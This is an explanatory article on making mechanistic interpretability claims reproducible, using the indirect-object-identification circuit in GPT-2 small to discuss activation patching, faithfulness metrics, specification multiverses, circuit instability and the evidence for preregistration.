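# Reproducible tests of interpretability claims: frozen prompts, fixed analysis plans, staged pilots and open benchmarks

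## What interpretability claims are and what it means to reproduce one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why the network answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those answers with claims about particular internal parts, for example that a few components copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

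An interpretability claim is a statement about how a model's internal parts produce a behaviour, specific enough to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual ways to arrive at one. A researcher can split the network into parts and ask what each part does, or start from a human concept and look for the part that represents it. Either way, the result is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Testing it is difficult because the researcher usually has many reasonable ways to run the test, and they don't all give the same answer.

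### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

In between, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

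h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can single one out, remove it, or replace it with something else.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every prompt. So a finding about activations is always first a finding about the prompts that produced them.

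### The running example

Much of the work on testing interpretability claims uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

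Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. That percentage compares only the two names. Out of all possible tokens, the correct name had an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run of the task. So we can't say how well GPT-2 small does IOI without first fixing the prompts and the metric.

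The task suits this kind of work because the answer is a single token and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads, use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

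### Four kinds of claim

The account of those 26 heads is a *circuit* claim. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given task. Three other kinds of claim are common, and each requires different evidence.

A *probing* claim is that a property can be read from the model's activations. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from the activations at some layer. On the IOI sentences, a probe might learn to tell which name occurred twice. High accuracy would show that the information is present at that layer, but as Barez and colleagues stress, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

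A *feature* claim is that some pattern in the activations stands for a concept. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns spread over many neurons, most often a direction in activation space. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to both predict the concept and affect the behaviour associated with it. They also recommend retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point to check whether the same features appear.

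Finally, a *steering* claim is that adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, changes what the model does. For instance, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The effect may also depend on the strength of the steering and the wording of the prompt, and steering may have unintended effects on other behaviour.

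### One step of activation patching

Circuit claims rest largely on activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) applies it to IOI with pairs of prompts that differ in one word.

- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
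- Corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The procedure takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run.

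The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 4.0 on the clean prompt, −4.0 on the corrupted prompt and −2.0 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch caused by the whole gap between clean and corrupted:

(−2.0 − (−4.0)) / (4.0 − (−4.0)) = 2.0 / 8.0 = 0.25

So this head restores a quarter of the lost behaviour. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The researcher repeats the step for every head and averages over many prompts (Zhang and Nanda used 500).

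A sweep like this suggests which components to investigate, but it can miss important ones. With this corruption and this metric, Zhang and Nanda's sweep flagged only one of the three Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had needed a finer technique that patches the connection between two chosen components, along with a good deal of manual inspection.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is *sufficient to restore* the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is *necessary to maintain* it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no visible effect. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy.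 When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can find. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is the right answer, but the sentence still repeats a name. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repetition, so the experiment picks out components that respond to repetition itself. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold for the prompts used and don't by themselves extend to others.

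### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has proposed a circuit, the natural check is to disable everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness. In the form used by MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods introduced in Mueller (2025), it is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric averaged over the prompts, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit active, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated (switched off). If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 1.0 for the ablated model and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of what the full model adds over the ablated one.

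Wang and colleagues calculated faithfulness differently. They took the gap between model and circuit, 0.46, as a share of the model's 3.56, and concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. On the invented numbers above, their method gives 3.4 / 4.0, or 0.85, where the ratio gives 0.8. For an imperfect circuit, the two methods agree only when the ablated model scores zero, so readers comparing faithfulness figures across papers have to check which method each paper used.

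"Switched off" also needs a definition. Setting a head's output to zero is simple, but later components may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Other replacements are reasonable too, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small choices like this often change the score significantly.

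A circuit can also score well and still be a wrong or partial account of the model. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit, without the backup heads, and it came about as close to the full model's performance as their main circuit did. They then removed the same heads from both their main circuit and the full model to see whether their scores would stay close. For some sets of heads, found by deliberate search, the scores differed by up to 3.09, on a task where the intact model scores 3.56.

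### Three meanings of "it reproduces"

Suppose a paper reports a faithfulness of 0.8. A sceptical reader could want to know any of three things, and the literature uses overlapping terms for them. *Stability is Stable* (2023) notes that the ACM, the main professional society for computing, changed its definitions of "reproducible" and "replicable" to bring them closer to those of the US National Academies. The terms here follow *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020).

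A result is *reproducible* if the same code on the same data gives the same number. In this example, someone else runs the original code on the original prompts and checks that the result is 0.8.

*Is it replicable?* A replication changes the data, using new prompts or another model, and checks whether the finding is the same. One test would use names and templates that weren't in the original study, and a harder one would use a larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names as the Name Movers do.

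A claim is *robust* if other defensible analyses give the same conclusion. To test this, the analyst keeps the prompts the same and changes the metric, the ablation method or the threshold for including a component. One complete set of such choices is a specification. For IOI, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that the resulting description of the circuit differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications.

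A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. Code can return 0.8 on every machine even if its author tried thirty specifications and published only the best. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that open code is not enough, because releasing the final experiment makes it reproducible but does not reveal the versions that were abandoned.

### The practices, and which question each one serves

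A *frozen prompt set* is the exact list of inputs to a study, fixed before anyone sees the results. The researcher usually publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Freezing mainly helps reproducibility, because other researchers then know exactly which data to use. It can also help replicability if the researcher keeps some prompts unseen as a held-out set for the final test.

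An *analysis schema* is a written, preferably machine-readable, statement of the measurements, exclusions, thresholds and rules for reaching a verdict. For experiments on language models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) calls for the prompts, the rules for valid outputs, the outcome as a formula and the rule for choosing the model. A circuit study would also need to specify at least the ablation method and the rule for circuit size. The schema helps other researchers reproduce a study, and they also need it to test robustness, because they can't vary choices that were never written down.

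*Preregistration* is a time-stamped commitment to hypotheses and analysis before anyone has seen the results. It prevents a researcher from running many analyses and reporting only the favourable one, but it doesn't establish that the result is robust, because the other analyses might have disagreed. To test that, the researcher has to register a range of specifications and report them all, as Mahale did.

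Preregistration also makes it possible to distinguish confirmatory from exploratory work. *Confirmatory* work tests a prediction fixed in advance, and when it uses fresh prompts, it directly tests replicability. *Exploratory* work searches data for patterns to test later. Most claims worth testing begin this way, but exploratory work doesn't yet answer any of the three questions. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a preregistered study of models of fluid flow, labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, where post hoc means that the authors chose the analysis after seeing the relevant results. Heimersheim and Nanda use "confirmatory" differently, for any patching that checks a proposed circuit as a whole, whether or not anyone fixed the prediction beforehand.

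A *pilot* is a small run that tests a study's design rather than its hypothesis. Its most direct use for reproducibility is to show whether the code runs and gives the same number twice. It can also reveal that the model fails the task, in which case there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Pilots also carry a risk, because a researcher who tries fifteen prompts and registers the fifteenth may have picked the one that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose how many versions they tried.

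A *review gate* is a point at which a study stops unless it meets written conditions. It supports replicability by keeping the held-out prompts unseen until the design has met those conditions. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), the researchers checked the tasks and measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then moved to one with 7 billion. The study did not pass its strict behavioural screen on the larger model, so they stopped that stage before its planned causal experiments.

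## How far a finding moves when the analysis changes

Fixing an analysis in advance takes time and rules out improvements that a researcher thinks of later, so it is worth doing only if findings depend on choices the researcher could reasonably have made differently. Findings about circuits do depend on such choices, often heavily, although some of the most striking figures turn out to be smaller when examined closely.

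### The arithmetic of undisclosed choice

Suppose a researcher looks for an effect that doesn't exist, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. A single analysis has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the researcher runs twenty independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

A reader who sees only the positive result will assume a 5% risk of error, when the procedure that produced it had a 64% risk.

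Real analyses are rarely independent, because they usually share a dataset and a model. If all twenty always gave the same answer, the risk of a false positive would stay at 5%. If they formed two independent groups of ten, with perfect agreement inside each group, the researcher would in effect be running two tests, and the risk would be 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The real risk usually lies between 5% and 64%, and we can't calculate it without knowing how strongly the analyses are correlated.

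A researcher who looks at the data, picks the analysis that seems sensible and runs only that one may well have picked another if the data had looked different. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to analysing data in many ways at once, shows how quickly the number of options grows. Four decisions with three, two, three and two options give 36 possible analyses, of which a paper normally reports one.

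Circuit studies often report a faithfulness score or a list of components rather than a significance test, so there may be no 5% false-positive rate to inflate. But a researcher can still pick the best of 36 scores, which matters more the further apart the scores are.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, from August 2026, measures how far a finding moves when the analysis changes, using the IOI task on GPT-2 small. Its motivation is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation on how a system reaches its decisions. Circuits are an obvious source for that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and tool, but different defensible settings, would file the same description.

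The study crossed seven analytic choices, including the metric, the prompt variant and the random seed, with every option taken from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 specifications, all of which Mahale preregistered in a time-stamped public code repository. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a standardised statement of its properties, including its size and the band of layers it occupies, so two statements can differ only if the circuits do.

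Two numbers summarise the result:

flip rate = pairs of specifications with different claims / all pairs

modal share = specifications with the commonest claim / all specifications

Ten specifications form 45 pairs. If five specifications give claim A, three give B and two give C, then ten pairs agree on A, three on B and one on C, and the other 31 disagree. The flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69, and the modal share is 5/10, or 0.5.

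In Mahale's grid, 7,561 specifications produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2% and the commonest claim had a modal share of 41.1%. The circuits themselves had little in common. An edge is a connection between two components, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. (This is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

An obvious response is to make everyone use the same setting for whichever choice matters most. Mahale calculated how much this would help.

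| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Flip rate removed | Flip rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.138 | 0.594 |
| Prompt variant | 0.008 | 0.724 |
| Random seed | 0.001 | 0.731 |

The metric was the most influential of the seven, but most of the disagreement remains even when the metric is the same. The tiny effect of the prompt variant may be specific to this grid, since other studies have found that different inputs can yield different circuits.

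### How much of the 73% is circuit size

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim. One of the seven documented discovery objectives did not run on the standard task of its own software library. Mahale had fixed the rule for discarding specifications in advance and repaired nothing afterwards, but the discards were uneven across the metrics, so the remaining 7,561 specifications are not a balanced sample of the grid.

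Circuit size is a bigger complication. It results from the rule that sets the threshold for including an edge, and wasn't itself one of the seven choices. Since the statement mentions size, two circuits can count as different claims largely because one is bigger. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 0.27, a larger drop than standardising any of the seven choices would give.

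Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same size.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
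| 5,000 | 625 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In about half of the specifications, those with circuits of up to 200 edges, discovered circuits are steadier than random ones, as we'd expect if the discovery methods pick up something real about the model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits are steadier. Random circuits that large nearly always lead to the same statement, presumably because a random draw of a thousand edges covers much the same layers every time.

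The 0.27 also somewhat understates how often the claim flips, because it includes the 2,692 specifications with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all gave one claim. Random circuits of those sizes all gave one claim too, so the agreement there is not evidence that discovery works. Without those two sizes, the average flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 0.45.

These results come from one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with a grid of 924 cells and written criteria for what would count as a refutation, but had not yet run it when the paper was written. Mahale had also designed a second task but not run it. Mahale calls this the limitation most likely to change the number, but doesn't predict in which direction.

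### Different circuits, or one mechanism described differently?

Two circuits that share few edges might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, 2026) argues that structural differences between circuits are not enough to show that their mechanisms differ. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to evaluate the circuits edge by edge and test whether a circuit found under one condition also works under another.

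Mahale addresses this objection with agreement measures from Bayat Makou's paper. If two circuits implement the same mechanism, they should get the same examples right and wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but chance would produce nearly all of that agreement, given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

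That reply is weaker than it looks, because the low kappa shows that the circuits fail on different examples but not that the circuits that perform well rely on different mechanisms. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 0.51 to 0.95. If "correct" means preferring the right name to the wrong one, a circuit with 51% accuracy is choosing almost at random, and two such circuits will have a kappa near zero whatever they contain. At 95% accuracy there are few errors to compare, and they may be mostly noise. The transfer tests that Bayat Makou calls for would be better evidence of whether the mechanisms differ.

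### A criterion for filing a claim

Mahale also turns the modal share into a rule for deciding whether a claim is fit to file. The analyst lists every choice that a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. After running the whole set, the analyst may file the commonest claim at tolerance α if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of specifications would have to give the same claim. Mahale's most common claim, which 41.1% of specifications gave, would pass only with a tolerance of about 59%. The analyst also has to report the flip rate, how many specifications failed for each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

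The modal share appeals to a regulator because nobody has to decide which analysis is correct. But the analyst still chooses which analyses to list, and a short list of similar ones will give a high modal share. The citation requirement excludes indefensible analyses, but it doesn't make the analyst include defensible ones that might weaken the finding. Vague claims also pass more easily than precise ones, since "the circuit is somewhere in the upper half of the model" is hard to contradict. A regulator would need to check the list of analyses and the wording of the claim as well as the share.

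### Choices that change the question

Some disagreement between specifications arises because they test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the 2024 study that first showed the problem in detail, took the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues as given and varied only the test of it. Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
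- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
- what value to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token position or only some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The study compared seven earlier papers on these six choices, and no two had made all of them the same way.

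Wang and colleagues' method gave the IOI circuit a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token position lowered it. Depending on the combination of choices, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%, where it preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which ablated single edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

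The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first also gave a substantially higher score on their circuit. Scores vary widely between individual prompts, which the averages don't show, and a few are in the tens of thousands of percent.

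Tiny models show most clearly why there may be no single right score. Researchers can compile a simple program into a transformer's weights, so they know the true algorithm. In one such model, which computes the share of x's in the text so far, one edge carries only the tokens' positions. Setting that edge to zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information and breaks the model. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation method. Earlier work scored three automatic discovery methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation and found that they fell short, although all three used or approximated replacement from another prompt. When they were adjusted to work on edges and scored against the circuit defined by replacement, all three recovered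 it perfectly.

A commenter on *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* objected that a clear enough question determines which kind of ablation is correct. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should set activations to zero. The paper partly supports this view by recommending zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose between the names.

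This makes large flip rates somewhat less troubling. Two analysts who use different ablations and get different circuits may both be right about different questions, and some of Mahale's 73.2% could be such cases. But a clearer question won't settle every analysis choice. In the 2024 study, the score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and a researcher can't work out how many to use from a theory of what the circuit does.

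### Noise, and explanations that fit equally well

Even when the question is the same, the estimate can be noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A discovery method scores each edge by the effect of patching it, averages the scores over a set of prompts, and keeps the edges that pass a cutoff. The scores vary from prompt to prompt. On GPT-2 small, where the researchers could compute the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates the effect from gradients instead of running every patch, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The cutoff adds to the instability, because an edge that barely passes in one sample can fail in the next.

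Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure how much circuits change when the prompts are resampled. For each task, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and reran circuit discovery on each. The average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, based on at least 100 resamples.

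The circuit also changed when the data stayed the same and the settings varied. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than a given one, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The reported Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

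Their equally low figure for IOI, 0.071, deserves less weight. The IOI circuits on that model had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time, so we learn mainly that circuits which don't work are also unstable. The Jaccard index also treats every edge as equally important, so, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit could keep its core edges while its peripheral ones change and still score badly.

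Some of this noise is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identifies the sources of variation across new samples, rephrased prompts and individual prompts, and reduces that variation where desirable.

But more data can't help if several explanations fit the model equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and in an earlier study Méloux and other colleagues tested for it in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that language models also have almost non-overlapping circuits that each perform the same task faithfully. Its search method penalises overlap, so the result shows that such alternatives exist, but not how often an ordinary search would find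 them. Non-identifiability would produce instability like that in the bootstrap results, but Méloux and colleagues point out that small samples and crude approximations would too.

### The comparison is a choice as well

All of these studies depend on some measure of how similar two circuits are, and that measure has its own settings. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, for example, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew exactly what each task required. They then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero used the same attention heads.

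For each model, Sheng and Fu took the ten heads with the most selected connections. The average overlap was 0.666, equivalent to two lists sharing eight heads. But many heads had the same score, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so the same heads tended to fill both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, keeping the same models and circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028.

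High overlap can mean little without a baseline. When a circuit was extracted twice from the same model, groups of connections overlapped at 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped at 0.75 to 0.77.

Other findings changed less with the analysis. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of starting the models' final stage of training, and ranked them by the proportion of the model that the circuit takes up. The rankings stayed the same when they repeated the extraction and when they represented attention heads differently. So on this synthetic task, the data supported a claim about which training condition leads to smaller circuits, but not the claim that two models share the same heads. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, threshold, tie-breaking rule and random baseline with any claim of overlap.

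### What a fixed plan can't do, and what to report instead

Following a preregistered plan keeps analysts from searching for a convenient answer, but it doesn't make an arbitrary specification the right one. If every analyst in Mahale's study had preregistered one specification and followed it exactly, any two of them would still have reported different statements 73% of the time.

A fixed plan can also commit a researcher to a misleading test. Mahale predicted that the filed statements would disagree by at least 0.10 more than the circuits' behaviour did. The pooled gap was 0.33, so the prediction passed. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the gap was below 0.10 at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale rightly reported the planned result and the breakdown together.

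The usual remedy for arbitrary choices is a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible specification, or a sample of them, and reports the whole distribution of results. Mahale's grid is an example. Researchers often display the distribution as a specification curve, which sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices change the result. They can also test the significance of the curve as a whole. One way is to remove the effect from the data, for instance by shuffling labels, and repeat the entire set of analyses many times. This deals with the correlation problem in the twenty-test example, because the shuffled runs have much the same correlations as the real ones.

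Psychologists have used multiverse analysis for a decade, with mixed results. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, value it mainly as a way to criticise and reflect on a study, and warn against taking it too seriously as a source of answers. In one of their examples, a specification curve across three datasets suggested that any link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was small. Critics then ran their own curve on the same data with different choices, looking specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. The two sides were now arguing about which analyses to include instead of which single analysis to run.

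Mixing different questions in one multiverse can also exaggerate how much a finding varies. Rohrer and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a study that had found very large variation between specifications. The critic who reanalyzed it settled on a single question, and much of the variation came from models that didn't make sense for that question. For circuits, this suggests running a separate multiverse for each ablation method that defines a different task. Within each one, the researcher would vary only what the question leaves open, such as the seed, the sample of prompts or the cutoff.

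Readers also tend to treat the most common result as the most probable one. Hall and other researchers call this the "illusion of probability" in a 2022 survey, discussed by Rohrer and colleagues, of ways to display multiverse results. A claim that 41% of specifications support doesn't have a 41% chance of being true, though Mahale's modal share is easy to read that way. The share depends on how many options the analyst lists for each choice and on which specifications fail. A third of Mahale's surviving specifications produced circuits of just 10 edges, so those circuits count for a third of the modal share whether or not anyone should take them seriously.

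The work needed to build a multiverse is becoming less of an objection. Jessica Hullman (2026) notes in a blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, that an AI agent can already build one from a paper with little effort. That also makes it easy to build several and publish the most flattering, so researchers should register the set of specifications before running it. The *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool* offers a guided form for this.

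If the specifications disagree, the researcher can still report what they have in common. For example, the exact heads in a circuit might change with the cutoff while nearly every specification places the circuit in the same few layers. The evidence then supports the claim about layers, provided that random circuits of the same size don't fall in those layers just as often.

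## When to fix the plan in advance, and what that proves if the model is already public

Researchers who preregister at the start of a project have to choose measurements for something nobody understands yet, but if they wait until the end, they may only be writing down what they already know. Preregistration also takes work, so it's reasonable to ask whether it improves research at all. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, which adopted it after a series of failed replications.

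### The evidence from psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated a set of published studies. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result but only 36% of the replications did, and that the effects were about half as large. Psychology's published record was therefore too favourable, but we can't determine the cause from these figures. Small samples, flexible analysis and journals that prefer positive results would each make the record too favourable, and preregistration directly addresses only flexible analysis.

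A stricter format, the Registered Report, also stops the journal from choosing studies by their results. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Practical routes to preregistration*. Researchers submit their introduction and methods before collecting any data, and reviewers assess the question and the design. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. The researchers then carry out the plan and submit the full paper. They can add analyses they thought of later, but can't base the main conclusions on them. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

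Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. They suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both could explain the gap.

Authors choose which studies to submit as Registered Reports, which weakens this comparison. A promise to publish is most useful to someone with a risky idea or a doubtful finding to replicate, so Registered Reports may simply test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. The two groups of studies can also differ in subject. Binney and colleagues audited *Cortex* and found that nearly half of its ordinary papers studied people with a neuropsychological condition, but only one of its 62 Registered Reports did.

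A comparison of more closely matched psychology studies found almost no gap. It paired 193 preregistered studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year. About 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116), but people who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

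Registration may help only when the plan is detailed. Abel Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) in economics trials. According to the blog Absolutely Maybe, they found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to have less p-hacking. Outside review may also help. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity.

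None of this evidence comes from interpretability, and all of it is correlational. But it suggests that posting a vague, timestamped hypothesis achieves little, and that a detailed plan someone else has criticised may achieve more. A researcher whose venue doesn't offer Registered Reports can still get advice on the design by asking a colleague to review the plan before the run, though without the promise of publication.

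### The case against an early plan

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, so a better-controlled test doesn't help if that link is weak. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

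For example, suppose a researcher registers the prediction that the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues will reach a faithfulness of 0.8, and it does. This supports their account of the mechanism only if rival accounts predict a lower score. But their cruder circuit scores about as well, so the result isn't evidence for one circuit over the other. The researcher needs a different test, even though the prediction was registered.

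*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a reply on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, accepts nearly all of the critics' main arguments but still defends preregistration as a practical guard against bias. It argues that a strong theory would ideally dictate the analysis, but that in practice even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. This seems right for interpretability, where theories of how a circuit works leave open many choices about how to test them.

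The Psychonomic Society's *#PSprereg* (2019), an online debate among psychologists, raised other objections. Klaus Oberauer pointed out that a registered plan is as arbitrary as any other, which Mahale's results support. Richard Morey worried that preregistration could become a ritual that makes researchers less sceptical about their own data. Danielle Navarro proposed that computational modellers can be more transparent with open notebooks and public version control. Interpretability researchers already work in code, so they could adopt her suggestion with little effort. A full history would reveal abandoned analyses that a registration might not mention, but it wouldn't commit anyone to a criterion for success.

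The most important objection to fixing a plan early is that interpretability is still largely a science of discovery. If a plan had been frozen before anyone knew about GPT-2 small's backup heads, the small effect of disabling the Name Mover Heads might have counted as evidence that the Name Mover Heads don't matter. Even Mellor, Corker and Whaley, who want researchers to preregister whenever possible, acknowledge in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* that confirmatory methods can be a very inefficient way to explore.

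### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to avoid fooling itself by judging its research on proxy tasks, rather than by fixing plans in advance. Proxy tasks are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a longer-term goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes this approach and explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

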